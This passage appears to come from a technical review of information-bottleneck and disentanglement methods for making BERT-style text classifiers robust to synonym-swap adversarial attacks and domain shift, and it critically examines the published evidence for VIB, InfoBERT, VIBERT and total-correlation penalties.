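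1. **A noisy encoder.** For each input x, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every coordinate of z. It then draws z from the normal distribution with these values, p(z|x).
2. **A bound on the first term.** By definition, I(z;y) = H(y) − H(y|z). The true p(y|z) is unknown, so a classifier q(y|z) stands in for it. The divergence between the two cannot be negative, which gives I(z;y) ≥ H(y) + E[ln q(y|z)], where E is an average over the data and the noise. H(y) is fixed by the data, so training can raise this bound only by reducing the usual prediction error, −ln q(y|z).
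3. **A bound on the second term.** I(z;x) is the average divergence of p(z|x) from p(z), the distribution of z over all inputs. A standard normal distribution r(z) stands in for p(z). This gives I(z;x) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))], and the excess is the divergence of p(z) from r(z).
4. **The loss.** Combining the bounds, dropping the constant H(y) and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise: E[−ln q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].
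5. **Training through the noise.** The encoder computes z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal. The randomness in ε does not depend on the network's parameters, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust μ and σ.

The divergence for one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), and the total is the sum over coordinates. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32 nats. A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 give ½(1 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0.5 nats.

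To see what the setting with the lower penalty loses, suppose every positive review has the mean above, every negative review has the same mean with a minus sign, and the two are equally common. In the first setting the means are 4 apart, or eight standard deviations, so z identifies the sentiment almost perfectly. In the second they are 2 apart, or two standard deviations, and a classifier that splits at zero misclassifies 16 per cent of draws. The information about sentiment falls from 0.693 nats to about 0.337. The penalty falls by much more, 1.82 nats, because it is only an upper bound on the information.

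Moving from the first setting to the second reduces the penalty by 1.82β and adds at least 0.356 nats of prediction error, so it lowers the loss only if β is above about 0.2. A bottleneck can keep sentiment and still drop the reviewer's spelling, because dropping a coordinate that records spelling eliminates its penalty without adding prediction error. Any positive β therefore pushes that coordinate towards a mean of 0 and a deviation of 1, where it is pure noise.

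Alemi and colleagues tested VIB on images of handwritten digits. With β at 0.001, the error rate fell from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent. Once β passed about 0.01, z carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart, and the error rate rose sharply. They also reported greater robustness to adversarial images. Their intuition was that the encoder maps each image to a cloud of points, which makes it hard for a tiny change to the image to affect the classification.

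### InfoBERT

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the word vectors output by BERT's first layer. Their method, InfoBERT, penalises the information each vector carries about its word. A second training term does something close to the opposite, raising the mutual information between selected words and the representation of the whole sentence. To select these words, InfoBERT ranks all words by how strongly a change to their vectors would affect the loss, then excludes the most sensitive, which are too easy to attack, and the least sensitive, which are probably useless.

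The main test was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a set that people wrote to fool such models, the large version of BERT scored 26.5 per cent, worse than guessing. The compression term alone raised this by little more than one point, to 27.7. The second term alone raised it to 28.0, and both together raised it to 29.2.

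InfoBERT's large gain on examples from TextFooler, an attack that swaps in synonyms, may come mostly from the fact that InfoBERT was not the model under attack. The attack had produced the examples beforehand by targeting plain BERT, which got none of them right. InfoBERT got 36.7 per cent right on one of the two datasets, but plain RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT with no defence, got 56.6 per cent right on the same examples. On examples made against RoBERTa, InfoBERT raised BERT's accuracy only from 44.9 to 45.4 per cent.

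Wang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the difference between how much information z carries about the label on clean text and on attacked text. The bound shrinks as each word vector carries less information. The proof assumes an encoder without noise, in which a word's vector identifies the word unless two words share a vector. Moving the vectors closer together without merging them therefore leaves the information unchanged. But the penalty in InfoBERT treats each vector as the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed width, and it works by changing the distances between vectors. The theorem therefore gives limited support to the method as implemented.

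### VIBERT

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues placed a VIB layer between BERT's sentence representation and the classifier, and called the result VIBERT. Their main concern was overfitting to small datasets. On SNLI, a standard inference dataset, VIBERT beat BERT by 2.7 points with 200 training examples and by 0.4 points with 6,000.

Compression accounts for only part of VIBERT's gain over BERT. On RTE, a small inference dataset, BERT scored 67.9 per cent and VIBERT scored 70.5. A version of VIBERT with β set to zero, which keeps the extra layers but removes the compression penalty, scored 69.6. Across the three small datasets in this comparison, this version kept between about 53 and 83 per cent of the gain.

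To test the method under domain shift, they trained on 6,000 SNLI examples and evaluated on 15 inference datasets. VIBERT did better than BERT on 13 of them and scored 5.5 points higher on average across all 15. Training on a second dataset, MNLI, gave an average gain of 3.8 points, with results ranging from a loss of 4.8 to a gain of 16.8. This is fairly good evidence that the method helps across datasets, but they chose the settings for each target dataset using labelled examples from it, which a developer facing an unfamiliar domain would not have.

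They also tested the diagnosis directly. Inference datasets often contain shortcuts. For example, a word such as "nobody" in the second sentence may hint at a contradiction, whatever the first sentence says. They froze each trained encoder and trained a new classifier to predict the label from the second sentence alone. On SNLI's development set, it reached 53.7 per cent with BERT's representations and 36.7 with VIBERT's, where chance is about 33. VIBERT's representation therefore seems to hold much less of the shortcut. However, the comparison slightly favours VIBERT, because the new classifier received noisy samples of z, whereas VIBERT itself predicts from the mean of z, without noise. The noise may have hidden some of the shortcut from the classifier.

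### A bottleneck after BERT's last layer

Zhang and colleagues argued that InfoBERT compresses too early, because a word's vector in the first layer does not yet reflect its context. They put the bottleneck after BERT's last layer and reduced its output vector from 768 numbers to 100 or 200. Their loss has the same form as VIB's, except that training also adjusts the mean and standard deviation of the reference distribution. Accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs improved as they moved the bottleneck to later layers.

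Their experiment, unlike InfoBERT's, ran each attack afresh against each model. The attacks altered at most 15 per cent of the words. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), news items (AG News) and full film reviews (IMDB).

| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25.3 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| InfoBERT | 31.5 | 65.0 | 32.2 |
| Best adversarial training method | 34.6 | 59.0 | 48.2 |
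| Bottleneck after BERT | 37.6 | 68.6 | 52.2 |
| Bottleneck plus adversarial training | 40.4 | 70.8 | 64.3 |

With the bottleneck alone, clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of BERT's. These are large gains, and InfoBERT does much better here on news and full reviews than the earlier transferred examples suggested. However, some adversarial training methods did better than the bottleneck on AG News and IMDB against BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit on altered words, the bottleneck's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler fell to 21.1 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for BERT.

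To check whether the bottleneck keeps the right features, they deleted each word of an attacked sentence in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct label fell. Words with the same sentiment as the sentence made a net contribution of 4.6 per cent in the bottleneck model and −7.9 per cent in the baseline. But the baseline classified only 2.7 per cent of these sentences correctly, compared with 37.1 per cent for the bottleneck model. A model that misclassifies a sentence will tend to score badly on this measure, so the result adds little to the accuracy figures.

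### What compression can lose

A bottleneck keeps a feature only if it helps predict the training labels enough to justify the information needed to encode it, whether or not the feature is robust. Non-robust features are predictive by definition. If "wonderful" is the predictor of sentiment in film reviews that takes the least information to encode, the training objective favours keeping it over a subtler cue, even if an attacker could easily replace the word and the subtler cue would have survived the attack. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expect the opposite for shortcuts. They hypothesise that it takes many superficial features to match a few deep ones, so the deep ones take less information to keep. Their results on SNLI fit this hypothesis, but it may not hold for every task, because a shortcut can be a single word that takes very little information to encode.

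Compression can also discard features that are useful in a new domain, such as words about waiting times, and a classifier later trained on a few restaurant reviews cannot recover them from z. DisIB, a variant of the method, addresses this loss by encoding the information left out of z in a separate representation.

Even for sentiment, too much compression can make a model easier to attack. Suppose that, in the two settings above, a typo moves the mean of z by 0.5 towards zero, where the label changes. This is a quarter of the distance to zero when the mean is 2, and half when the mean is 1. Compression helps only if it shrinks the typo's effect by a larger factor than it shrinks the distance to zero.

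Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern on SST-2, where accuracy under attack first rose and then fell as they increased β. At β = 1 the two sentiments formed separate clusters. At β = 5 the clusters had moved close together, and at β = 10 the boundary between them was unclear and clean accuracy dropped sharply. Making the bottleneck too small also lowered accuracy under attack. They conclude that too narrow a bottleneck filters out robust features as well, so the method depends on finding a good β, which they chose using held-out data.

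### Noise as a defence

The noise in a bottleneck may protect a model by misleading an attack, regardless of what z contains. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to see which one matters most. If the model adds fresh noise at every query, the attack may pick the wrong word. Suppose that, without noise, deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.10 and deleting "the" lowers it by 0.02. If each probability the model returns has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attack will rank "the" above "wonderful" about 13 per cent of the time. In a review with many unimportant words, one of them will often rank first.

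*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) describes AdvFooler, a defence that has no bottleneck and adds random noise to a model's internal representation. In one case, the noise caused an attack to rank "Yesterday" as the most important word in the text. Noise can therefore disrupt an attack even if the representation keeps all of its non-robust features. An attacker can respond by repeating each query and averaging the results. In the example above, 25 repetitions would cut the noise to 0.01 and make the wrong ranking very unlikely, but would require 25 times as many queries.

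It is unclear how far this applies to the results of Zhang and colleagues, because they do not say whether their model adds noise at test time. TextFooler used 2,078 queries per IMDB review against their model and 611 against BERT, but an attack that keeps failing makes more queries whatever the reason for the failure. Rerunning the attacks with the mean of z instead of random draws would settle the question.

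For continuous inputs such as images, the corresponding problem is gradient obfuscation. An attacker with full access to a model uses its gradients to find a damaging change, and a defence can make those gradients misleading even though damaging changes still exist. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) re-tested bottleneck models with several stronger attacks of this kind. It concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence and that gradient obfuscation had probably inflated earlier results. This weakens the original case for VIB as a defence, although the re-test did not cover attacks that replace words.

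Defenders have replied that their models pass the standard checks for obfuscation. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) proposes a variant of the method and reports three such results. Many-step attacks do more damage than one-step attacks, attackers with access to the model's internals do more damage than attackers without it, and unlimited changes to the input reduce accuracy to chance or zero. A model with obfuscated gradients would often fail one of these checks. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) found a noise-based defence that passed a list of five such checks even though its robustness came mainly from obfuscation. The paper recommends also testing with attacks that average over the noise.

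VIBERT provides better evidence for this view, at least for domain shift. It predicts from the mean of z, and nobody designed the other datasets to exploit its weaknesses, so its gains on them cannot come from confusing an attacker. The gains could still come partly from the extra layers, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran the version without a penalty only on the small datasets, not on the 15 used to test domain shift. Wu and colleagues keep the bottleneck but add a penalty on total correlation, because they argue that compression alone does not separate the remaining features.

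## The view that one representation should become several independent ones

A bottleneck limits how much information z contains but does not control how that information is arranged. The reviewer's opinion and the film's genre could still share coordinates, so an unfamiliar genre could disturb the part of z that records the opinion. Wu and colleagues therefore have the network produce several representations of each text, make a prediction from each, and combine the predictions. A penalty during training is meant to keep the representations separate. In their experiments, accuracy rose both under attack and in new domains. But neither of their two penalties, as printed, would separate the representations, so it is hard to attribute the gains to disentangling.

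### Several predictions from one text

The network computes a label in four steps:

1. The encoder maps the text x to K representations, z1, …, zK. The paper never states the value of K.
2. A separate output layer, or head, turns each representation zi into its own logits, li.
3. The network adds the logits with weights: l = w1l1 + … + wKlK.
4. The softmax function converts l into probabilities.

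Suppose K is 5, every weight is 0.2, and a film review is positive. A head's margin is its positive logit minus its negative logit, and the five margins are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The combined margin is 2, so the probability of "positive" is 0.88. If a typo moves one head's margin from 2 to −3, the combined margin falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73, but the label stays positive. If the typo lowers all five margins by 5, the combined margin falls to −3 and the label becomes negative.

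Adding logits, unlike taking a vote, lets a single badly disturbed head outweigh the rest unless something limits the size of its logits. If the typo moves that one head from 2 to −9, the combined margin is −0.2 and the label flips, even though four of the five heads still predict "positive".

If each head is a single linear layer, the arrangement is also less new than it looks. Multiplying each zi by its own matrix and adding the results gives the same logits as joining the representations end to end and multiplying the long vector by one large matrix, which is what an ordinary classifier does. In the VIB version the parts are closer still to an ordinary z, because each is a single number with its own normal distribution. Any benefit then has to come from a larger z or from the penalties that Wu and colleagues add in training. They offer two versions:

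- **L2.** Loss = prediction error + λ × the Euclidean distances between the representations.
- **VIB with total correlation.** Loss = prediction error + β × the VIB penalty + λ × TC(z1, …, zK | x).

λ sets the strength of the separating penalty, and β has the same role as in the ordinary bottleneck.

For domain shift, the argument is that separate representations could keep general features apart from domain-specific ones. In a model trained on film reviews, one head might respond to words such as "wonderful", and another to remarks about plots and actors. The second head would have little to respond to in a restaurant review, but the first could still give the right answer because "wonderful" means much the same there.

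This argument has a gap because the network learns its weights from film reviews alone. If plots and actors predict sentiment well in those reviews, the film-specific head gets a large weight, and without any restaurant reviews nothing in training can reduce it. The method then relies on that head producing small logits on unfamiliar text. Neural networks often give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, so the head may produce large logits instead.

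### Heads that fail separately

For small perturbations, the argument is the usual one for ensembles, which are groups of models that decide together. Suppose a random typo flips each of five heads with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the majority decides. The majority flips if three, four or five heads do:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

Combining the heads nearly halves the failure rate if they fail independently. But if the same typos flip all five heads, the majority still flips with probability 0.3, and the extra heads don't help. If the heads behave as one in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the rate is about 0.23.

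Voting also raises the failure rate once each head fails more than half the time. If each head flips with probability 0.6, the majority flips with probability 0.68. This hardly matters for ordinary typos, which seldom flip most predictions. Voting might seem useless against a strong attack, because such attacks defeat an undefended model on most inputs.

An attack, however, searches through many altered texts, and it defeats the ensemble only if a majority of heads fail on the same text. Suppose each altered text flips a given head with probability 0.05. An attacker who tries 30 of them defeats a single head 79 per cent of the time. The probability that one text flips at least three of five independent heads is about 0.0012, so 30 attempts succeed only 3 per cent of the time, and independent failures would be a strong defence against a search this short.

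A longer search would erode this protection. With 2,000 attempts, the same attacker would defeat the majority 90 per cent of the time. The tests of the bottleneck after BERT's last layer showed that attacks on long film reviews can use about that many queries. An attacker also keeps the changes that lower the combined score instead of drawing altered texts at random, so it moves towards texts on which several heads are weak together. Heads that fail separately on random typos may therefore fail together under attack, and only an attack on the whole ensemble can measure how much protection remains.

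### Results in new domains

In 2020, Wu and colleagues tested domain shift on five pairs of source and target domains. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, accuracy in the new domain rose from 90.12 to 91.43 per cent. A sentiment classifier trained on Yelp reviews, mostly of restaurants and other local businesses, improved from 87.4 to 89.8 per cent on Amazon product reviews. These gains cut errors by about 13 and 19 per cent, a worthwhile improvement for a method that needs no target-domain text in training.

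The paper gives no error bars. The "±0.73" among its results is the size of a gain, not a margin of error. The lack of error bars matters most for the smallest test set, of 400 restaurant reviews, where the gain was 1.8 points, or about seven reviews. At an accuracy in the high eighties, a score on 400 reviews has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Both models were presumably tested on the same reviews, so a fairer test is to count the reviews that only one of them classified correctly. Suppose there were 17 such reviews for the new model and 10 for the old one. The difference of seven would have a standard error of about five, so chance alone could easily have produced it. Retraining a network from a different random starting point can also change its accuracy, which adds uncertainty for all five pairs. Gains on several pairs are more convincing than a gain on one, but repeated training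 runs would have been better evidence.

Better accuracy on Amazon reviews could also mean that the classifier is better at sentiment in general. If its accuracy on new Yelp reviews had also risen by 2.4 points, the drop between the domains would be unchanged. This distinction matters for the claim that separate representations isolate what two domains have in common, though not for someone who only wants a better classifier. A direct test would be to remove one head at a time and check whether some heads matter only in the source domain while others matter in both.

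### Results under attack

The attack experiments used IMDB, AG News and SNLI. One of the attacks, PWWS, replaces words with synonyms, beginning with the words whose replacement seems likely to do the most damage. On IMDB, a convolutional network, an older type of model that looks for patterns in short runs of words, had the following accuracy under PWWS:

| Version | Accuracy under attack (per cent) |
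|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.1 |
| L2 | 21.4 |
| VIB | 36.1 |
| VIB with total correlation | 40.2 |

The full method more than doubled the baseline's accuracy, and VIB alone produced most of the improvement. The network still failed on about 60 per cent of reviews. By the arithmetic above, an attack that beats one head about four times in five should rarely beat a majority of five heads that fail independently. The heads in this network, however many there were, therefore probably shared many weaknesses. This inference is rough, because an attack adapts to the model and the network adds logits instead of counting votes.

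The most useful control would be a network with K heads and no penalty, which would separate the effect of extra heads from the effect of disentangling. None of the four scores clearly comes from such a network. Noise is also a problem for the two VIB scores, because if the tested network drew its representations at random for each query, some of the protection may have come from misleading the attack.

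The comparison also lacks a strong competing defence. Wu and colleagues took their datasets and set-up from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), but left that paper's defence out of their tables. That defence starts from the synonyms an attacker may use, which it draws from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms close and move merely related words away.

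During training, Zhou and colleagues' defence replaces each word's vector with a random mixture of the vectors of the word and its synonyms. For "wonderful", the mixture might be 60 per cent "wonderful", 30 per cent "marvellous" and 10 per cent "superb". It also includes synonyms of the synonyms, at lower weights, because an attacker may already have replaced "wonderful" with "marvellous", which has different synonyms. The defence then searches for the mixtures that most increase the model's error and also trains the model on them. When the model classifies a new text, it draws several mixtures and combines the predictions.

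Zhou and colleagues report that their method consistently beat other recent defences on both clean and attacked text. Comparing it with the disentangling method would not be entirely fair, because training on synonym sets prepares a model for exactly the attacks that use them, whereas a penalty on representations requires no knowledge of the attack. But a developer choosing a defence against synonym attacks would still want to compare their results. The published figures show that the disentangling method improves on an undefended network, but not whether it beats the best alternative of the time.

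Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalties. Accuracy under attack changed with the weight on total correlation, which seems to support the view that separation itself matters. However, the combined method's IMDB scores in the main results match no single setting in this sweep. They may come from a separate training run, or they may combine the best results of several settings. If they combine settings, they would overstate the accuracy a developer could achieve, because a developer has to choose one setting before seeing the attack.

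The paper also includes a heatmap from a trained model. The model is the L2 version according to the caption but the total-correlation version according to the text, so the heatmap is weak evidence about either penalty. Even if it were clear which version produced the heatmap, seeing well-separated representations in it would not establish that they were independent or that each had its own meaning.

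### The L2 penalty as printed

The printed L2 formula adds the distances between representations to the loss, so minimising this penalty during training moves the representations closer together. For example, suppose two one-number representations are z1 = 1 and z2 = 3, and the penalty is λ(z1 − z2)² with λ = 0.1. Its derivative is −0.4 with respect to z1 and 0.4 with respect to z2. One training step of size 1 on the penalty alone moves z1 to 1.4 and z2 to 2.6, reducing the distance from 2 to 1.2, and further steps reduce it more.

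This penalty is smallest when all K representations are identical. Each head then receives the same vector, and if the heads are linear, their weighted sum is equivalent to a single linear layer on that vector. The method would then produce one representation instead of the several it was intended to produce. In practice, the prediction error may stop the representations from merging completely, but the penalty still pushes them to be more alike rather than more independent.

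Reversing the sign to subtract the distances creates a different problem, because the loss then has no minimum. The encoder can multiply every representation by 10 while the heads divide their weights by 10. The logits and predictions stay the same, but the distances are ten times as large, so the loss is lower. The network can repeat this without limit. Training might look successful because the distances grow steadily, even though the representations hold the same mixture of features as before.

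Fixing the length of every representation would close this loophole, because the network would then have to change the directions of the vectors. But two vectors at right angles can still contain the same information if one is a rotated copy of the other, so no version of the distance penalty establishes independence.

The L2 version scored 3.3 points higher than the baseline under PWWS. If the code matched the formula, pulling the representations together produced the gain, or at least did not prevent it. If the code used the opposite sign, the gain might come from pushing the representations apart, from the additional heads or from a change in the scale of the logits. The gain could also be chance, as there are no error bars. Under any of these explanations, it is not good evidence for disentangling.

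### The total-correlation penalty as printed

The second penalty has a more basic problem. For a given input x, each part zi has its own normal distribution, and the encoder draws its noise separately. The joint distribution of the parts, given x, is then exactly the product of their individual distributions:

p(z1, …, zK | x) = p(z1 | x) × … × p(zK | x).

The total correlation given x is therefore zero for every input, whatever the encoder has learned, as it was for the two noisy copies of x in the earlier example.

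A term that is always zero also has a gradient of zero, so multiplying it by λ = 0.1 or λ = 100 makes no difference to training. If the code had followed the formula, changing the weight on total correlation could have affected accuracy only through randomness in training or in the attack. Estimating the term from random draws of z would not help, since the joint density and the product are equal at every point.

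The sweep nevertheless shows an effect, so the code very likely computed something other than the formula. It may have measured dependence across a batch of texts instead of within each text, or it may have given the parts shared noise, which would make them dependent even for a fixed x. The weight is λ in the formula but γ in the sweep results, a small mismatch consistent with the experiment having diverged from the formula. Without repeated runs, chance is also a possible explanation, though a less likely one.

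The preprint has one public version, from September 2020, and its listing links to no code, so a reader cannot check which of these happened. These objections are inferences from the printed formulas about what caused the improvement, and the measured accuracies could still be correct. Someone who reimplements the method from the paper would get VIB with an extra term that does nothing.

Fixing x has a sensible motive, even though it fails here. Heads that all predict the label correctly must depend on one another across the dataset. Suppose two heads are each right 80 per cent of the time, half of all reviews are positive, and the heads make their errors independently. They are both right on 64 per cent of reviews and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent, and their predictions have 0.07 nats of mutual information. A penalty on dependence across the dataset would discourage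 this agreement, even though an ensemble needs accurate heads that make independent errors.

The voting argument requires the heads' errors to be independent given the correct label. A penalty could target this by comparing only reviews with the same label. In the example, the heads would show no dependence among positive reviews or among negative ones, so the penalty would not change either head. It would act only when the heads tended to fail on the same reviews. Independence given the label is a stronger condition than independence for a fixed x with separate noise, which holds automatically, and it suits voting better than independence over all reviews.

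### Total correlation over a whole dataset

Researchers working on images had already developed a penalty that does measure dependence over a dataset. It uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that encodes an image into a noisy z and then reconstructs the image from z. The VAE's loss has the same form as VIB's, with reconstruction error in place of label error. A well-known variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty on z by a factor β greater than 1, and this had often produced representations whose coordinates looked meaningful.

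Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, set out to explain why. They write q(z|x) for the distribution of z given one image and q(z) for its distribution over all images in the dataset. With a reference distribution p(z) whose coordinates are independent, the average penalty splits exactly into three terms:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(z;x) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zj) ‖ p(zj)).

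The first term is the information that z contains about the image. The second is total correlation over the dataset, and the third measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from its reference. The split follows from adding and subtracting ln q(z) and the logarithms of the separate densities q(zj) inside the average.

For the same two noisy copies, with noise of variance 1, the average penalty against a standard normal reference is 1.00 nats. This is the sum of 0.55 nats of information about x, 0.14 nats of total correlation, and 0.31 nats from the mismatch between the coordinates' variance of 2 and the reference variance of 1.

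A β-VAE with β = 4 multiplies all three terms by 4, so the penalty becomes 4.00 nats. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation, so with β = 6 the penalty becomes 1.72 nats. It penalizes dependence six times as strongly as an ordinary VAE does, without adding pressure to discard information about the image.

The network can eliminate the total correlation in this example by turning z2 into pure noise. It then loses 0.20 nats of information about x, because two noisy measurements carry more information than one. This loss may be worthwhile for a compact description of an image, but it is a drawback for an ensemble, because the penalty has removed a second measurement that might have survived a perturbation of z1.

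The same split applies to VIB whenever its reference distribution has independent coordinates, as the usual standard normal does. The VIB penalty then already includes total correlation over the dataset, with weight β. Comparing VIB with and without a working total-correlation penalty therefore compares a larger and a smaller weight on dependence, even though the names suggest that plain VIB ignores dependence.

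### Estimating it in training

Dependence over a dataset is harder to compute than dependence within one input. Computing q(z) for a single draw of z requires the distribution of z for every image in the dataset. Averaging over a random batch of images gives a poor estimate, because most images give a particular z a density close to zero and the image that produced it is usually missing from the batch.

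Chen and colleagues always include that image and adjust the weights accordingly. For a dataset of N images and a batch of M, they estimate

ln q(z) ≈ ln [(1/(NM)) × Σ q(z|xj)],

where the sum runs over the batch, and average this over the draws of z in the batch. They do the same for each coordinate separately and take the difference. The estimate is biased, because it is on average too low for ln q(z), but it needs no further network. *Disentangling by Factorising*, published in the same month with an equivalent penalty, trains a second network to distinguish draws of z from draws whose coordinates have been shuffled.

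Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, note that the total correlation estimate needs large batches, and that with small ones the method behaves in practice much like a β-VAE. With a batch of one image, the sum has a single term, q(z|x), which equals the product of its coordinates' densities, so the estimated total correlation is a constant with no gradient. This matches the zero in Wu and colleagues' formula, apart from the constant. Developers often fine-tune language models with batches of only a few dozen texts, so anyone adapting the penalty to text would have to check that it measured total correlation.

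### Independence and meaningful parts

Chen and colleagues separately tested whether low total correlation leads to meaningful coordinates. They used images of simple shapes and synthetic faces for which they knew the generating factors, such as position, rotation and lighting. To compute their score, the mutual information gap (MIG), they take the information a factor shares with its most informative coordinate, subtract the information it shares with the second most informative one, and divide the difference by the factor's entropy. They then average over all factors. A perfect score is 1.

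Lighting in the face images takes 11 equally common values, so its entropy is 2.40 nats. If the best coordinate holds 1.8 nats about lighting and the next-best holds 0.6, lighting contributes (1.8 − 0.6)/2.40 = 0.5 to the score. If the best two hold 1.2 nats each, lighting contributes zero, however much information they hold jointly. The score therefore penalises both spreading a factor over several coordinates and storing it twice.

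β-TCVAE models with lower total correlation had higher MIG scores across different values of β, when results were averaged over 40 random starting points. The relation was weaker for β-VAE. These results reasonably support the link between independence and meaning on these datasets, where the factors were mostly independent by construction. Results for single runs were much less reliable. The better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored relatively well, but others with the same settings did poorly.

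When the factors in the face images were correlated, β-TCVAE could still find them, but less often. The factors in real text are correlated too. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) states that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for meaningful disentangling. In the earlier toy example, the mixed scores for acting and plot are independent, but neither matches acting or plot alone. Even a correct implementation of the penalty proposed for text could therefore leave the opinion, the genre and the spelling spread over all K parts.

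### Image autoencoders under attack

The strongest evidence that a total-correlation penalty improves robustness also comes from images. An attack on a VAE tries to make it reconstruct the wrong picture. In one example from Willetts and colleagues, the attacker starts with a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman and adds a distortion so that the VAE returns something resembling the editor Anna Wintour. The attacker does this by searching for the distortion d that minimises

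KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|target)) + λ‖d‖,

where λ now sets the price of a large distortion. When the first term is close to zero, the encoder treats the two photographs as the same image, and everything computed from z will go wrong.

Increasing the weight on total correlation raised the attacker's minimum loss on images of shapes, chairs and faces. Very large weights reversed part of this gain in many cases, perhaps because training then put less emphasis on accurate reconstruction. The loss also compares models imperfectly, because the same distance between two encodings gives a different divergence when the encoder adds more noise.

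Classification accuracy is easier to interpret. Willetts and colleagues trained classifiers on z and attacked the encoder, using photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and of ten kinds of object (CIFAR10). The accuracy without the attack is the attacked score plus the reported drop.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy (per cent) | Under attack (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary VAE | 72 | 15 |
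| SVHN | β-TCVAE | 69 | 46 |
| SVHN | Seatbelt-VAE | 78 | 57 |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary VAE | 57 | 16 |
| CIFAR10 | β-TCVAE | 49 | 26 |
| CIFAR10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 48 | 39 |

On images of house numbers, the penalty tripled accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by three points. On CIFAR10 it raised accuracy under attack by ten points and lowered clean accuracy by eight, so whether it is worth using there depends on how often a user expects an attack. The attacker tried to make an image's encoding match that of an image with a different label, and did not attack the classifier directly. An attacker with access to both the encoder and the classifier might do more damage.

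Seatbelt-VAE is a deeper version with several layers of z and the penalty on the top layer. Adding the penalty to a standard chain of layers had not helped. Willetts and colleagues suspect that an attacker could manipulate the bottom layer, on which the whole reconstruction depended. In Seatbelt-VAE, the reconstruction depends on every layer. Language models also have many layers, so a penalty at one point in the network may protect little if an attack can go around it.

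They explain the protection in terms of gaps in the distribution of z. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, and half of all images lie near (1, 1) and the rest near (−1, −1). The coordinates always have the same sign, so either one predicts the other, and the total correlation is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. No training image lies near (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the decoder has learned nothing about these regions and may produce anything there, which an attacker can exploit.

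If the coordinates are independent and each is positive half the time, a quarter of the images must lie near each of the four corners, so the penalty pushes the encoder to fill such gaps. It also led to noisier encodings that overlapped more, so nearby values of z had to correspond to similar images. A β-VAE fills gaps too, but by pushing the encoding of every image towards the same distribution, which destroys information more quickly as β grows.

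A version of this could work for text. A classifier that receives z also has no training data in the gaps, and a smoother representation might keep a misspelt "wonderful" close to the correct spelling. But someone attacking an image can adjust every pixel slightly and follow the gradient towards a gap, whereas swapping in a synonym moves z in a jump that may be too large for local smoothing to offset.

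This mechanism does not require the coordinates to mean anything. Willetts and colleagues state that their improvements were not generally due to better disentanglement. They plotted MIG scores against the attacker's loss for face and chair models and found no simple relation. These models were all weakly disentangled, with MIG scores from about 0.05 to 0.20 out of a maximum of 1, so the comparison cannot rule out a benefit from much stronger disentanglement. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) also argues that these penalties can make a model harder to attack whether or not it has separated the factors behind the data.

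## The view that non-robust features must be identified and split off

A classifier that relies on the word "wonderful" will label most film reviews correctly, but an attacker can fool it by replacing that word. Neither a bottleneck nor a penalty on dependence does much to discourage this reliance. According to a third view, training must therefore identify which predictive features a small perturbation can reverse, and then keep those features out of the prediction.

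### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

The usual form of this diagnosis comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues' 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The label y is either 1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every input, within set limits, to make y × f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful, but its average under attack falls below zero.

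Suppose f is 1 when a review contains "wonderful" and −1 when it does not. As before, 80 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones contain the word, and half of all reviews are positive. The average of y × f(x) is then 0.6. An attacker who may replace "wonderful" with "marvellous", but not the reverse, can make f equal −1 for every positive review. The average becomes −1 for positive reviews and stays at 0.6 for negative ones. The overall average is therefore −0.2, so the feature is non-robust.

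A feature that is 1 when a review contains either word would survive this attack, but an attacker who may also misspell words could change it. A feature's robustness therefore depends on which changes the attacker may make, and a defence trained on one kind of attack may keep features that another kind can reverse.

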